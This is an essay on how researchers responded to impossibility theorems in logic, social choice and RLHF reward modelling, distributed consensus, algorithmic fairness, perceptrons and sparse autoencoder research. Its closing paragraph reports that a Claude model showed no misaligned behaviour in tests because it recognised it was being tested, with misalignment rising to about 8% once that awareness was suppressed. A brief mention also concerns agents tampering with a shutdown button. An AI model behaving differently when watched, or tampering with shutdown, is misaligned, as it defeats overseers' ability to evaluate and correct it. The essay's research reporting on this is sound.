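A few disagreed. Gödel noted in 1931 that there might be finitary proofs that S can't express, though he later gave up this reservation. Hilbert insisted in 1934 that the theorem only required a sharper use of finitary methods. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen argued in 1986 that the second theorem depends on how one expresses "S is consistent" inside S, and that a follower of Hilbert needn't accept the conditions the theorem places on that expression. These objections show that one needs a philosophical premise to conclude from the theorem that the programme failed.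 But the premise is very plausible, and nobody has produced a finitary consistency proof that logicians generally accept as meeting Hilbert's aim.

### What logicians did after Gödel

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen, who worked in Hilbert's circle at Göttingen, proved arithmetic consistent by adding one stronger principle, that a certain kind of countdown must end. In a simple version with two counters, each step either lowers the second counter, or lowers the first and resets the second to any number. This countdown must end, though nobody can say in advance how long it will take. Gentzen gave every proof a place in a far longer countdown, whose length logicians call ε₀, and showed that any proof of a contradiction could be turned into another one further down. Since the countdown can't continue forever, no such proof exists.

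Gentzen's argument is finitary except for the claim that the long countdown always ends, which arithmetic can't prove. Someone who doubts arithmetic may doubt that claim too, so Gentzen didn't give Hilbert the guarantee Hilbert wanted. But Gentzen did show how much extra strength such a proof needs, and logicians have since measured many other systems the same way.

Hilbert also asked whether a mechanical procedure could determine if any given statement follows logically from others, and computability theory grew from that question. To prove that no such procedure exists, Alonzo Church and Turing first had to define "mechanical procedure". Turing's definition, which he also used for the halting problem, became a foundation of computer science.

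Harvey Friedman began reverse mathematics in the 1970s. In this field, logicians start from a known theorem and work out which axioms are necessary to prove it. A surprising number of ordinary theorems are equivalent to one of a few standard sets of axioms. Stephen Simpson argued in 1988 that this partly fulfils Hilbert's programme. One of these systems uses infinite sets and proves much of standard analysis. Anything it proves about the outcome of finite calculations also has a finitary proof, so Hilbert was right that infinite methods are safe for that part of mathematics.

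### How social choice entered alignment

Peter Eckersley brought impossibility theorems of this kind into alignment in a 2018 paper, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. His main examples came from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations satisfies a short list of plausible conditions. He concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should leave some options unranked, or remain uncertain between several rankings, rather than have an ordinary utility function. Thornley later recommended unranked options as a way to stop agents from tampering with a shutdown button.

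Abhilash Mishra applied the theorems of Arrow and Sen to language models in 2023. He argued that no voting protocol can align one model with everyone. Like Eckersley, he used an impossibility result to argue for changing the goal of alignment, and he recommended aligning models with particular groups of users.

Later work examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the preference training described earlier, in which a reward model learns to score answers from people's comparisons. If people disagree because they want different things, fitting one score to all their comparisons amounts to holding a vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, this vote ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly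 drawn alternative. Ernst Zermelo had found the underlying equation in 1929 while studying how to rank players in a tournament.

In this idealised form, RLHF avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up independence, so a third answer can change the order of the other two. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. Against the other answers, A wins 60% of the time on average and B wins 57.5%. If someone adds a close paraphrase of C, A's average stays at 60% but B's rises to 63.3%, so B overtakes A. This is a practical concern because language models produce paraphrases easily. In 2025, Procaccia and colleagues proposed a remedy that gives less weight to crowded groups of similar answers. Their guarantee depends on a good measure of how similar two answers are.

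### How a reward model can overrule everyone

In practice, a reward model can't score each answer separately because it uses the same parameters for all of them, which lets it generalise to new answers. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that sharing parameters can violate even the weak Pareto condition when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's known features.

Suppose the features are formality and accuracy, measured relative to a plain answer. Everyone values accuracy, but 60% of people like formality and 40% dislike it just as much.

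| Answer | Formality | Accuracy | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very formal | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0.51 |
| Fairly formal, with errors | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 0.26 |
| Plain, with a small correction | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.005 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers the corrected answer to the plain one, but the learned reward ranks it lower. Both formal answers beat the plain one by 60% to 40%, even though one is three times as formal as the other. The model fits these equal margins better by rewarding errors, so it gives accuracy a weight of about −0.11. The unanimous comparison barely affects the fit because the corrected and plain answers are almost identical.

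Ge and colleagues also designed rules that respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) showed that the failure also occurs with richer reward models. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely agree perfectly in practice, but they think the failure matters because unanimous agreement is the strongest signal people can give. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) continues the study of linear reward models.

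### Methods that give up other premises

Some researchers have abandoned the single ranking. Kaizhao Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that a reward model can represent people's majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also proved that, in their model of random preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. One alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that lose no more often than they win in pairwise votes against any rival model's answers. For a single question, the ideal model chooses its answer by lottery. In Condorcet's example, it would give A, B and C a third of the time each. If one answer beats every other, it would always give that one.

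Others have followed Sen in looking for more information. Suppose 60% of people rate answer A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the rest rate A at 0 and B at 1. A wins most comparisons, but its average rating is 0.36 and B's is 0.70. Gölz and colleagues studied how much welfare a method can lose in this way. They assumed that people choose according to the Boltzmann-type formula, with a parameter η for how reliably they pick the answer they prefer. When η is large, choices reveal little about strength of feeling. With one comparison per person, no method can then guarantee a worst-case welfare loss smaller than a factor of about η/2, and Nash learning achieves this bound. For standard reward training without the usual penalty for changing the model too much, the worst-case factor is at least about η and at most of order η². Under some further assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead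 of one reveals enough about the mix of preferences to pursue other goals, such as avoiding answers that please some people but make others worse off.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to represent groups of people in proportion to their size. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) addresses strategic reporting, in which people misstate their preferences to get an outcome they like better. One method it studies picks a person at random and follows her preferences, which gives nobody a reason to lie. A single model can reproduce the lottery's average effect. The paper compares the consequences of such methods using people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language-model answers and trolley problems.

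The theorems therefore changed research on combining preferences without stopping it. Before them, alignment researchers often treated disagreement as noise around a shared answer. Many now ask which voting rule a training method contains and whether they want it. The theorems' effect on how companies train models is less clear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the links between these newer methods and social choice are still "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

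### Whether every impossibility result is a design specification

Guo takes Arrow's theorem as a precedent for a much broader claim, that "every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule". Guo says the theorems of Arrow, Turing and Rice all meet the three requirements for a design specification.

Arrow's theorem meets only the first part of Guo's definition, a computable boundary, which depends on the number of options and people. It doesn't measure how much is lost by violating one of Arrow's conditions or give a rule for choosing which one to drop. Black, Sen and auction designers had to add their own assumptions to get usable rules. The welfare result of Gölz and colleagues fits the definition much better, because it quantifies the loss and identifies a method that minimizes it. Elsewhere Guo says only that Arrow's theorem made the choice of condition to relax a research question,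 which is true but falls well short of a design rule.

Guo accepts that an impossibility result in AI would count against the principle if its only lesson for engineers were to "avoid this problem entirely", but knows of no such result in the four areas the thesis covers. This test is too easy to pass, because anyone can restate a theorem as advice to drop one of its premises, even if the purpose requires all of them. Guo also describes a failed attempt to combine two of the thesis's own guarantees as a limit of the same form, although the attempt produced neither a proof of impossibility nor a measured trade-off. If that form includes this case, it is hard to see what it would exclude.

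A stricter test is whether the result helps people achieve the purpose they had before it appeared. Hilbert's programme is the best counterexample among the cases here. He wanted a guarantee for all of mathematics that even a sceptic about infinity would accept, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show how to get one. Gentzen measured what was missing, and Turing answered a different question. Simpson's point is the best defence of Guo's view because it recovers part of the original guarantee, but it came more than fifty years later and covers only part of mathematics. Since Guo limits the test to AI, Hilbert's case does not formally refute the thesis, but it does refute the general version, that every impossibility result shows people how to get what they wanted.

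## What followed the impossibility theorems of distributed computing and algorithmic fairness

Hilbert never got the guarantee he wanted. Distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together over a network, offers a better example of an impossibility theorem that helped people design things. Its best-known theorem rules out something that banks and search engines constantly need, and researchers found ways around it within about two years. In 2016, researchers proved similar theorems in algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people, and people still disagree about how to respond.

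### Agreement among machines that may crash

Suppose three computers hold copies of a bank's records. When a transfer comes in, they must either all record it or all discard it. This is an example of the consensus problem, in which each machine starts with a value of 0 or 1 and all the machines that decide must choose the same value. Both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out a protocol that always chooses 0.

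In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous network if even one machine may crash. A deterministic protocol makes no random choices. In an asynchronous network, messages and machines may take any amount of time, so no machine can rely on a deadline. The result holds even if every message to a working machine eventually arrives, exactly once and without errors, and no machine sends false information.

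When one of three machines stops responding, the other two can't tell whether it has crashed or is just slow. If they go ahead without it, it may already have acted on a different decision, but if they wait, they may wait forever.

The proof calls the system undecided while both outcomes are still possible. It has three steps:

1. **Some starting position is undecided.** Some sets of starting values must lead to 0 and others to 1, unless some are undecided. By changing one machine's value at a time, we can get from the first kind to the second, so somewhere two positions with opposite outcomes would differ in only one machine. If that machine crashed immediately, the others couldn't tell the two positions apart and would decide the same way in both. So at least one position was undecided after all.
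2. **Any waiting message can arrive without settling the outcome.** Suppose a message to machine A settled the outcome whenever it arrived. Then at some point it would settle on 0 if it arrived now and on 1 if it arrived one step later, or the reverse. If machine B takes that extra step, the order makes no difference, so the outcomes can't differ. If A takes it, suppose A goes silent instead. The others have to decide without A, yet A's delayed steps could still lead to either outcome, which is a contradiction.
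3. **The system can stay undecided forever.** Let the machines take turns receiving their oldest message, and time each delivery as in step 2.

No machine crashes in this endless run, and every message arrives. Gilbert and Lynch explain in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that the possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a guarantee.

Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice", and asked for more realistic assumptions about timing and less strict requirements. They also gave a protocol for an easier case, in which a majority of the machines are working at the start and none crashes later.

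### Protocols that give up one premise

*Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* sorts two decades of responses into four groups, according to whether they add random choices, timing assumptions, failure detectors or stronger ways for machines to synchronise.

*Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) gave up determinism. Suppose at most two of five machines may crash. In each round, every machine sends out its value and waits to hear from three machines, possibly including itself. If all three have the same value, a majority of the five, it sends a second message endorsing that value. Otherwise, its second message endorses nothing. It then waits for three of these second messages. If it receives three endorsements, it decides on the value. If it receives one or two, it adopts the value for the next round, and if it receives none, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

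Two machines can't endorse different values in the same round, because each endorsement needs a majority. If one machine decides after receiving three endorsements, every other machine that finishes the round receives at least one of those three and adopts the same value. If no machine endorses a value, the coins will eventually match. The endless run from the 1985 proof is still possible, but it has probability zero, even if an opponent who knows everything about the machines controls the timing.

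Random choices can make the protocol very slow. If ten coins have to match, the chance that they do in each round is 1 in 512, and for fifty coins it is about 1 in 560 trillion. Ben-Or showed that the expected number of rounds stays constant if the number of possible crashes grows no faster than the square root of the number of machines.

Lynch, who proved the impossibility theorem with two colleagues, also helped find the most influential way around it. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer replaced full asynchrony with two alternatives: networks in which message delays have an unknown maximum, and networks in which a known maximum holds only after some unknown time. Their protocols never let two working machines disagree, however badly the network behaves, and reach a decision once delays stay within the limit for long enough.

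According to Gilbert and Lynch, machines on a network with reliable timing can reach consensus despite any number of crashes, but if the network becomes reliable only eventually, they can do so only if fewer than half of them crash. If up to f machines may crash, reliable timing allows consensus in f + 1 rounds of messages. A network that becomes reliable at an unknown moment needs f + 2 rounds after that moment.

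A third group of researchers gave the machines some information about crashes. Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) added a detector to each machine that lists the machines that seem to have crashed. The list may be wrong infinitely often. If a majority of the machines keep working, consensus is possible as long as, from some point on, every crashed machine is on some working machine's list and at least one working machine is on no working machine's list. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg proved in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus* that any detector that makes consensus possible must provide at least this much information.

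Nobody can build such a detector in a fully asynchronous network, because it would make consensus possible and contradict the theorem. In practice, each machine regularly sends a message that it is still running. If the message is late, the others mark that machine as possibly crashed. If the message then arrives, they remove the mark and wait longer next time. This works in many real networks because delays don't keep growing forever. If the detector keeps failing, the machines may never decide, but they still won't make conflicting decisions.

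Another option is to accept some disagreement. In k-set agreement, the machines may settle on up to k different values. Gilbert and Lynch describe a series of papers proving that this is possible if and only if at most k − 1 machines crash. If a system has to survive two crashes, the lowest limit it can guarantee is therefore three different values. A bank that must record a single balance can't use such a system, but designers can use the result to work out exactly how much agreement is possible.

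### Paxos

Leslie Lamport discovered Paxos, the best-known consensus protocol, while trying to prove that it couldn't exist. In his account of *The Part-Time Parliament* (1998), he recalls that engineers in the late 1980s claimed their file system would stay consistent through any number of crashes and make progress whenever a majority of its machines worked, which he thought was impossible. He submitted the paper in 1990, and all three referees considered it mildly interesting but not very important. It appeared eight years later, after engineers down the corridor had found that they needed the algorithm.

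*Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) describes the algorithm in two phases. In the first, a machine proposing a value picks a number and asks a majority of the machines to promise to ignore proposals with lower numbers. Each machine that promises also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any. In the second phase, the proposer asks the machines to accept the value from the highest-numbered proposal in these reports, or its own value if there were none. Once a majority has accepted the same proposal, its value is final. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so later proposers will learn of the value and have to propose it again.

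Two proposers can still block each other forever. One may get promises for proposal 1, but before any machine accepts it, the other gets promises for proposal 2. The machines then ignore proposal 1, so the first proposer tries again with proposal 3, which blocks proposal 2, and so on. The usual remedy is to elect one machine as leader and let only the leader propose. Lamport points out that, because of the 1985 theorem, a reliable election must use either randomness or real time. But even if the election fails and two machines both act as leader, the system still can't choose two different values.

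In computer science, safety is a guarantee that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness is a guarantee that something good eventually happens. Paxos guarantees safety unconditionally and liveness only when the network behaves well enough. The committee that honoured Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's paper, in DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), calls this approach the leading way around the theorem. Engineers have used it in many systems, including Google's Chubby service, which stores small files and coordinates access to shared resources. Raft, a 2014 protocol designed to be easier to understand, elects its leader using time-outs of random length. Irving and his colleagues drew a similar distinction for AI debate, accepting honest ignorance but not successful lies.

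### The CAP theorem and how people misread it

In 2000 Eric Brewer proposed a related limit for web services, and Gilbert and Lynch later proved a precise version of it. The theorem concerns three properties:

- **Consistency:** every answer is correct, as if there were only one up-to-date copy of the data.
- **Availability:** every request eventually gets an answer.
- **Partition tolerance:** the service copes with network failures that cut some servers off from others.

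Suppose a customer withdraws £100 through a server in London while the link to Edinburgh is down. The server in Edinburgh can't receive a record of the withdrawal. If someone requests the balance there, the server can give a balance that may be wrong, or wait until the link works again. It can't guarantee both a reply and a correct balance. The 1985 theorem assumes that messages always get through and that a machine may crash, so it neither directly implies this result nor follows from it.

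*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) explains that researchers had known about this trade-off since the 1970s. It became influential when large websites needed to keep running across continents. People summarised it as "pick two out of three", and some designers used it to justify databases that gave up strict consistency.

Brewer objected to this reading in 2012. Partitions are rare, so a service can normally be both consistent and available, and it has to choose between them only during a partition. It can also choose differently for different operations. For example, a shop can take an order during a partition and charge the customer's card afterwards. Each property also comes in degrees, so one service might be available 99% of the time and another 99.999%.

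Brewer (2017), in *Spanner, TrueTime & The CAP Theorem*, applied this to Google's Spanner database. Spanner gives up availability during a partition, so strictly speaking it doesn't escape the theorem. But he argued that it can be called "effectively" consistent and available if it fails no more than about once in 100,000 requests. His test is whether customers who want their own services to be highly available write code to handle Spanner's outages. If they don't, they are treating it as always available. Brewer worked for Google and admitted that he was biased, but his test depends on what customers do, which others can check.

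### The dispute about COMPAS

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide matters such as bail. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of one such tool, COMPAS, using the records of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

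Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom the tool had rated medium or high risk. A judge could therefore draw much the same conclusion from such a rating whether the defendant was Black or white.

Both sets of figures were right. Within five months, two papers had explained why a tool could hardly satisfy both sides.

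### Why the two standards conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which first appeared as a preprint in October 2016, connected the two standards through four quantities. For each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
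- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool rates high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates (1 − FNR) × pN of them as high risk. For every correct high rating, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong ratings by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

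If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or never identifies a reoffender. Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
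| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get a high rating in the first group as in the second, though a high rating is equally reliable in both.

In Broward County the base rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the formula, if COMPAS's PPV and FNR had been the same for both groups, its false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so the theorem explains much of the gap but not all of it. COMPAS also missed a larger share of white reoffenders, which no theorem required. The base rates count arrests, so they partly reflect where the police look for crime.

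Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They wanted scores to be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score, y, in both groups, and everyone else to have the same average score, x. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate, so

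(1 − p)x + py = p, which means x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If the base rates differ, this can hold for both groups only if y is 1 and x is 0. The tool must then predict perfectly, which no real tool does.

### How much approximate fairness allows

Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that keeping the differences in all their measures very small requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. This weakens the reply that the measures need not be exactly equal, but the theorem does not settle whether the differences people might accept in practice are large enough to help.

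We can test this by applying Chouldechova's formula to the Broward base rates and allowing each measure to differ by up to five percentage points between the groups. If both groups have a PPV of about 0.8 and an FNR of about 0.2, their false positive rates differ by 8 points. If the group with the higher base rate instead has a PPV of 0.825 and an FNR of 0.225, and the other group has 0.775 and 0.175, the gap falls to 2 points, so all three measures are within the tolerance. But COMPAS was much less accurate, with a PPV of about 0.6 and an FNR of about 0.35, and at those values the same adjustment only reduces the gap from 17 points to 7.

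This calculation doesn't show that anyone can train a model with those error rates. In 2023, Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this on five real datasets. Allowing a small margin of error, they found many models that kept all three measures close, even with moderate differences in base rates. Approximate fairness is therefore practical when tools are accurate and base rates don't differ too much between groups. It is less helpful in criminal justice, where predictions are poor and base rates often differ a lot. Adjusting the ratings separately for each race may also be illegal.

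### Whether fairness requires equal error rates

Others question whether fairness requires all the conditions. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that it doesn't require most of them, using an example in which people flip coins with known chances of landing heads.

In a simplified version, each person gets a coin at random and waits in one of two rooms. Some coins land heads 60% of the time and the others 20%, and a predictor that reads each coin's label predicts heads only for the 60% coins. Room A happens to have 100 of the 60% coins and 50 of the 20% coins, and room B has the reverse. On average, 80 people in room A get tails, and the predictor wrongly predicts heads for 40 of them. In room B, 100 people get tails, and it wrongly predicts heads for 20. The false positive rates are therefore 50% and 20%, even though the predictor treats everyone with the same coin alike and makes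 the best possible use of the information.

Hedden makes a strong argument that unequal error rates don't always mean unfair treatment. This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because people's true chances of reoffending are unknown. A score based on arrest records can be wrong in ways that depend on race, and unequal error rates may be a sign of this even if they aren't unfair in themselves. Hedden's argument doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement for fairness, but a calibrated tool can still omit information that would distinguish people within a group.

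In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Ben Green accepts that each mathematical definition of fairness captures something desirable, so any algorithm will violate at least one fairness principle. But he argues that the field defines its problem too narrowly when it takes a single decision as given and asks only how accurately an algorithm makes it. Policymakers can also change the social conditions that make the base rates differ, or change the consequences of the decision.

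Suppose a court jails people with high scores until their trial. A false positive can then make someone lose a job or a home. If the court instead sent them reminders and paid for their transport, the same false positive would do little harm. The gap between 20% and 5% would remain, but it would matter much less. Green's reply is the most useful of the three when officials can change the decision. It helps less when the consequences are hard to soften, such as when a hospital has more patients than organs to transplant.

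More recently, researchers have asked whether these definitions fit language models. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, first released in 2024, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argue that fairness frameworks either don't extend to general-purpose models or aren't feasible for them. Researchers can count a risk tool's errors because it makes one kind of prediction about a known population, but no single false positive rate covers a chatbot that writes letters, gives advice and summarises job applications for all sorts of people. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating models in particular contexts and setting standards for developers' responsibilities.

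### Why engineers settled on an answer sooner

Fischer and colleagues first reported their theorem in September 1982. Ben-Or published his randomised protocol the following year, and Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer presented theirs in 1984. Researchers had the main ideas early, but practical use took longer, as the history of Paxos shows. In algorithmic fairness, the theorems followed ProPublica's article within months. Hedden and Green replied about five years later, and no reply has become the standard answer.

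Speed alone is a poor comparison, because people had built databases that usually reached agreement before the theorem was published in 1985, and they learned from it which guarantee to stop promising. The larger difference is in what people wanted. A bank loses a great deal if its records conflict and very little if a transfer takes an extra second, so nearly everyone agreed on which condition to relax. With COMPAS, relaxing one condition means more innocent people in one group get high scores, and relaxing another means a high score is less reliable for one group than for the other. Each choice harms different people, and a theorem can't determine whose loss matters more.

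A weakened guarantee is also much easier to judge in distributed computing than in algorithmic fairness. Engineers can measure how often a service stops responding, and customers notice when it does. A defendant who gets a high risk score can't tell whether it was a mistake. If the court jails her because of it, nobody finds out whether she would have reoffended, so some errors can't be counted. Even when researchers can measure the gap between two groups, they need a separate argument about how large a gap is acceptable. The people who buy the tool are also rarely the ones it misjudges.

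## Negative results after which researchers did stop

Research continued after the theorems about voting, networks and fairness, which fits the view that a negative result mostly redirects work. Other cases count against that view. The best known involves a 1969 book about neural networks, and the clearest in alignment is a Google DeepMind team's 2025 decision after a favoured method lost to a much simpler one.

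### What *Perceptrons* proved

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort pictures into two classes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied its limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). In their model, a set of fixed units looks at a grid of black and white pixels, and each unit outputs 1 or 0 depending on the pixels it can see. The perceptron answers "yes" if

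Σ (weight × output) > θ, summed over all units.

Training changes the weights and the threshold θ, but not what each unit looks for.

One task they studied is parity, which means telling whether the number of black pixels is odd. Suppose there are two pixels, and each unit sees one of them and outputs 1 if it is black. When both pixels are white, the sum is 0 and the answer must be "no", so θ is at least 0. When one pixel is black, the answer must be "yes", so each weight is greater than θ. The sum of the two weights is therefore also greater than θ, and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both pixels are black. More training can't help, because no suitable weights exist.

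Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity on a grid of n pixels only if at least one unit takes input from all n. Parity depends only on m, the number of black pixels, so averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the pixels keeps all the answers correct and makes the weighted sum of the units' outputs depend only on m. If no unit takes input from more than k pixels, this sum is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. The answer changes n times as m rises from 0 to n, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. It can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n. A 20-by-20 grid therefore needs a unit that takes input from all 400 pixels, which defeats the purpose of combining many simple units.

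Another task is connectedness, which means deciding whether a black figure is all in one piece. Suppose each unit takes input from only a small region, and a long figure is in two pieces. Redrawing its left end joins the pieces, and so does redrawing its right end, but redrawing both separates them again. Each change alone must raise the sum above θ. Because no unit takes input from both ends, the effects of the two changes add up, and making both raises the sum even further. The perceptron then wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Minsky and Papert also proved that if units can take input from pixels anywhere on the grid, no fixed number of pixels per unit is enough for pictures of every size.

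These theorems don't cover networks with more layers. A network with one extra layer can easily tell whether exactly one of two pixels is black. One unit detects "at least one black", another detects "both black", and the output is "yes" if only the first is on. Researchers knew this in the 1960s but had no good general way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert wrote that in their intuitive judgement the extension to many layers was "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

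### Whether the book ended neural network research

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), questioned the common story that the book showed neural networks couldn't compute even simple functions, funding dried up, and the field lay dead until the 1980s. He agrees that people took the proofs to mean that neural networks could make no further progress and had to be abandoned. But he argues that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI, a rival approach that programs computers with explicit symbols and rules, was gaining institutions and control over funds. The story of a decisive proof helped to justify its position. Olazaran adds that people rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s, which suggests that the proofs alone had never determined how people interpreted the episode.

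His earlier and longer study, *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), describes how the work ended differently in three groups. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had struggled to train networks with several layers, and during the 1960s it moved to adaptive filters for signal processing. The group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to Shakey, a robot that planned its actions with symbolic methods. Both moves began before *Perceptrons* came out. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

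Funding is another competing explanation. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a chapter of an online course, Olazaran quotes an official of the US Office of Naval Research on how much less money his office gave Rosenblatt than the defence agency ARPA gave symbolic AI.

Papert (1988) mocked the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in which he had a role. But he admitted to some hostility behind the research in *Perceptrons*, and said that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were taking money and effort from better work.

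*Perceptrons* meets the four tests for an abandoned agenda less well than its reputation suggests. Part of the decline came too early for the book to have caused it, although this doesn't fully rule out the theorems as a cause, because the controversy that Olazaran describes was already under way in the late 1950s and early 1960s. But some researchers left for the practical reason that they couldn't train deeper networks, and the competition for funds would have hurt the field without any theorem. Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen and Kunihiko Fukushima also kept studying neural networks through the 1970s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with many layers, and the judgement that deeper networks were sterile turned out to be wrong.

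The book probably deepened and prolonged the decline by giving funders and students a respectable reason to stay away. If so, it did the most harm where readers treated a conjecture about deeper networks as one of its theorems.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "latents" chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers train it to reproduce the activations accurately while using few latents at a time, hoping that each latent will stand for one concept that people can name.

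Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, spent much of 2024 on SAEs. Nobody knows the "true" concepts inside a language model, so the team couldn't check directly whether SAEs had found them. It instead tested whether SAEs were useful for a task people already cared about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

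The researchers compared two kinds of probe for detecting whether a user wanted something harmful, using Google's Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters. A linear probe multiplies every number in the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. An SAE probe uses only one or a few latents from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a rule built from a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on accidents of the training data.

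The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of different kinds. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained. The test used jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training data.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0, a perfect score, on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. An SAE probe with a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One with around 20 latents did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

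The SAEs also lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. After the extra training on conversations, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. Using a latent for question marks, the researchers found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have used questions to identify harmless ones. They removed this clue, but doing so also helped the linear probe, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. They thought simpler methods could have found the clue too.

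### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind announced that they would give fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being. They called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", but other groups had found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from a model and for steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). They also thought that a real breakthrough should have produced clear successes more easily, and that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent advantages of SAEs, though it didn't rule out other uses.

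The team restated its reason in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It had concluded that SAEs weren't useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, not that they were useless. It had also moved away from the larger goal of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It said this was partly because AI was progressing rapidly and newer models showed more interesting behaviour to study.

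One of the team's examples came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness by subtracting a direction derived from one pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple technique.

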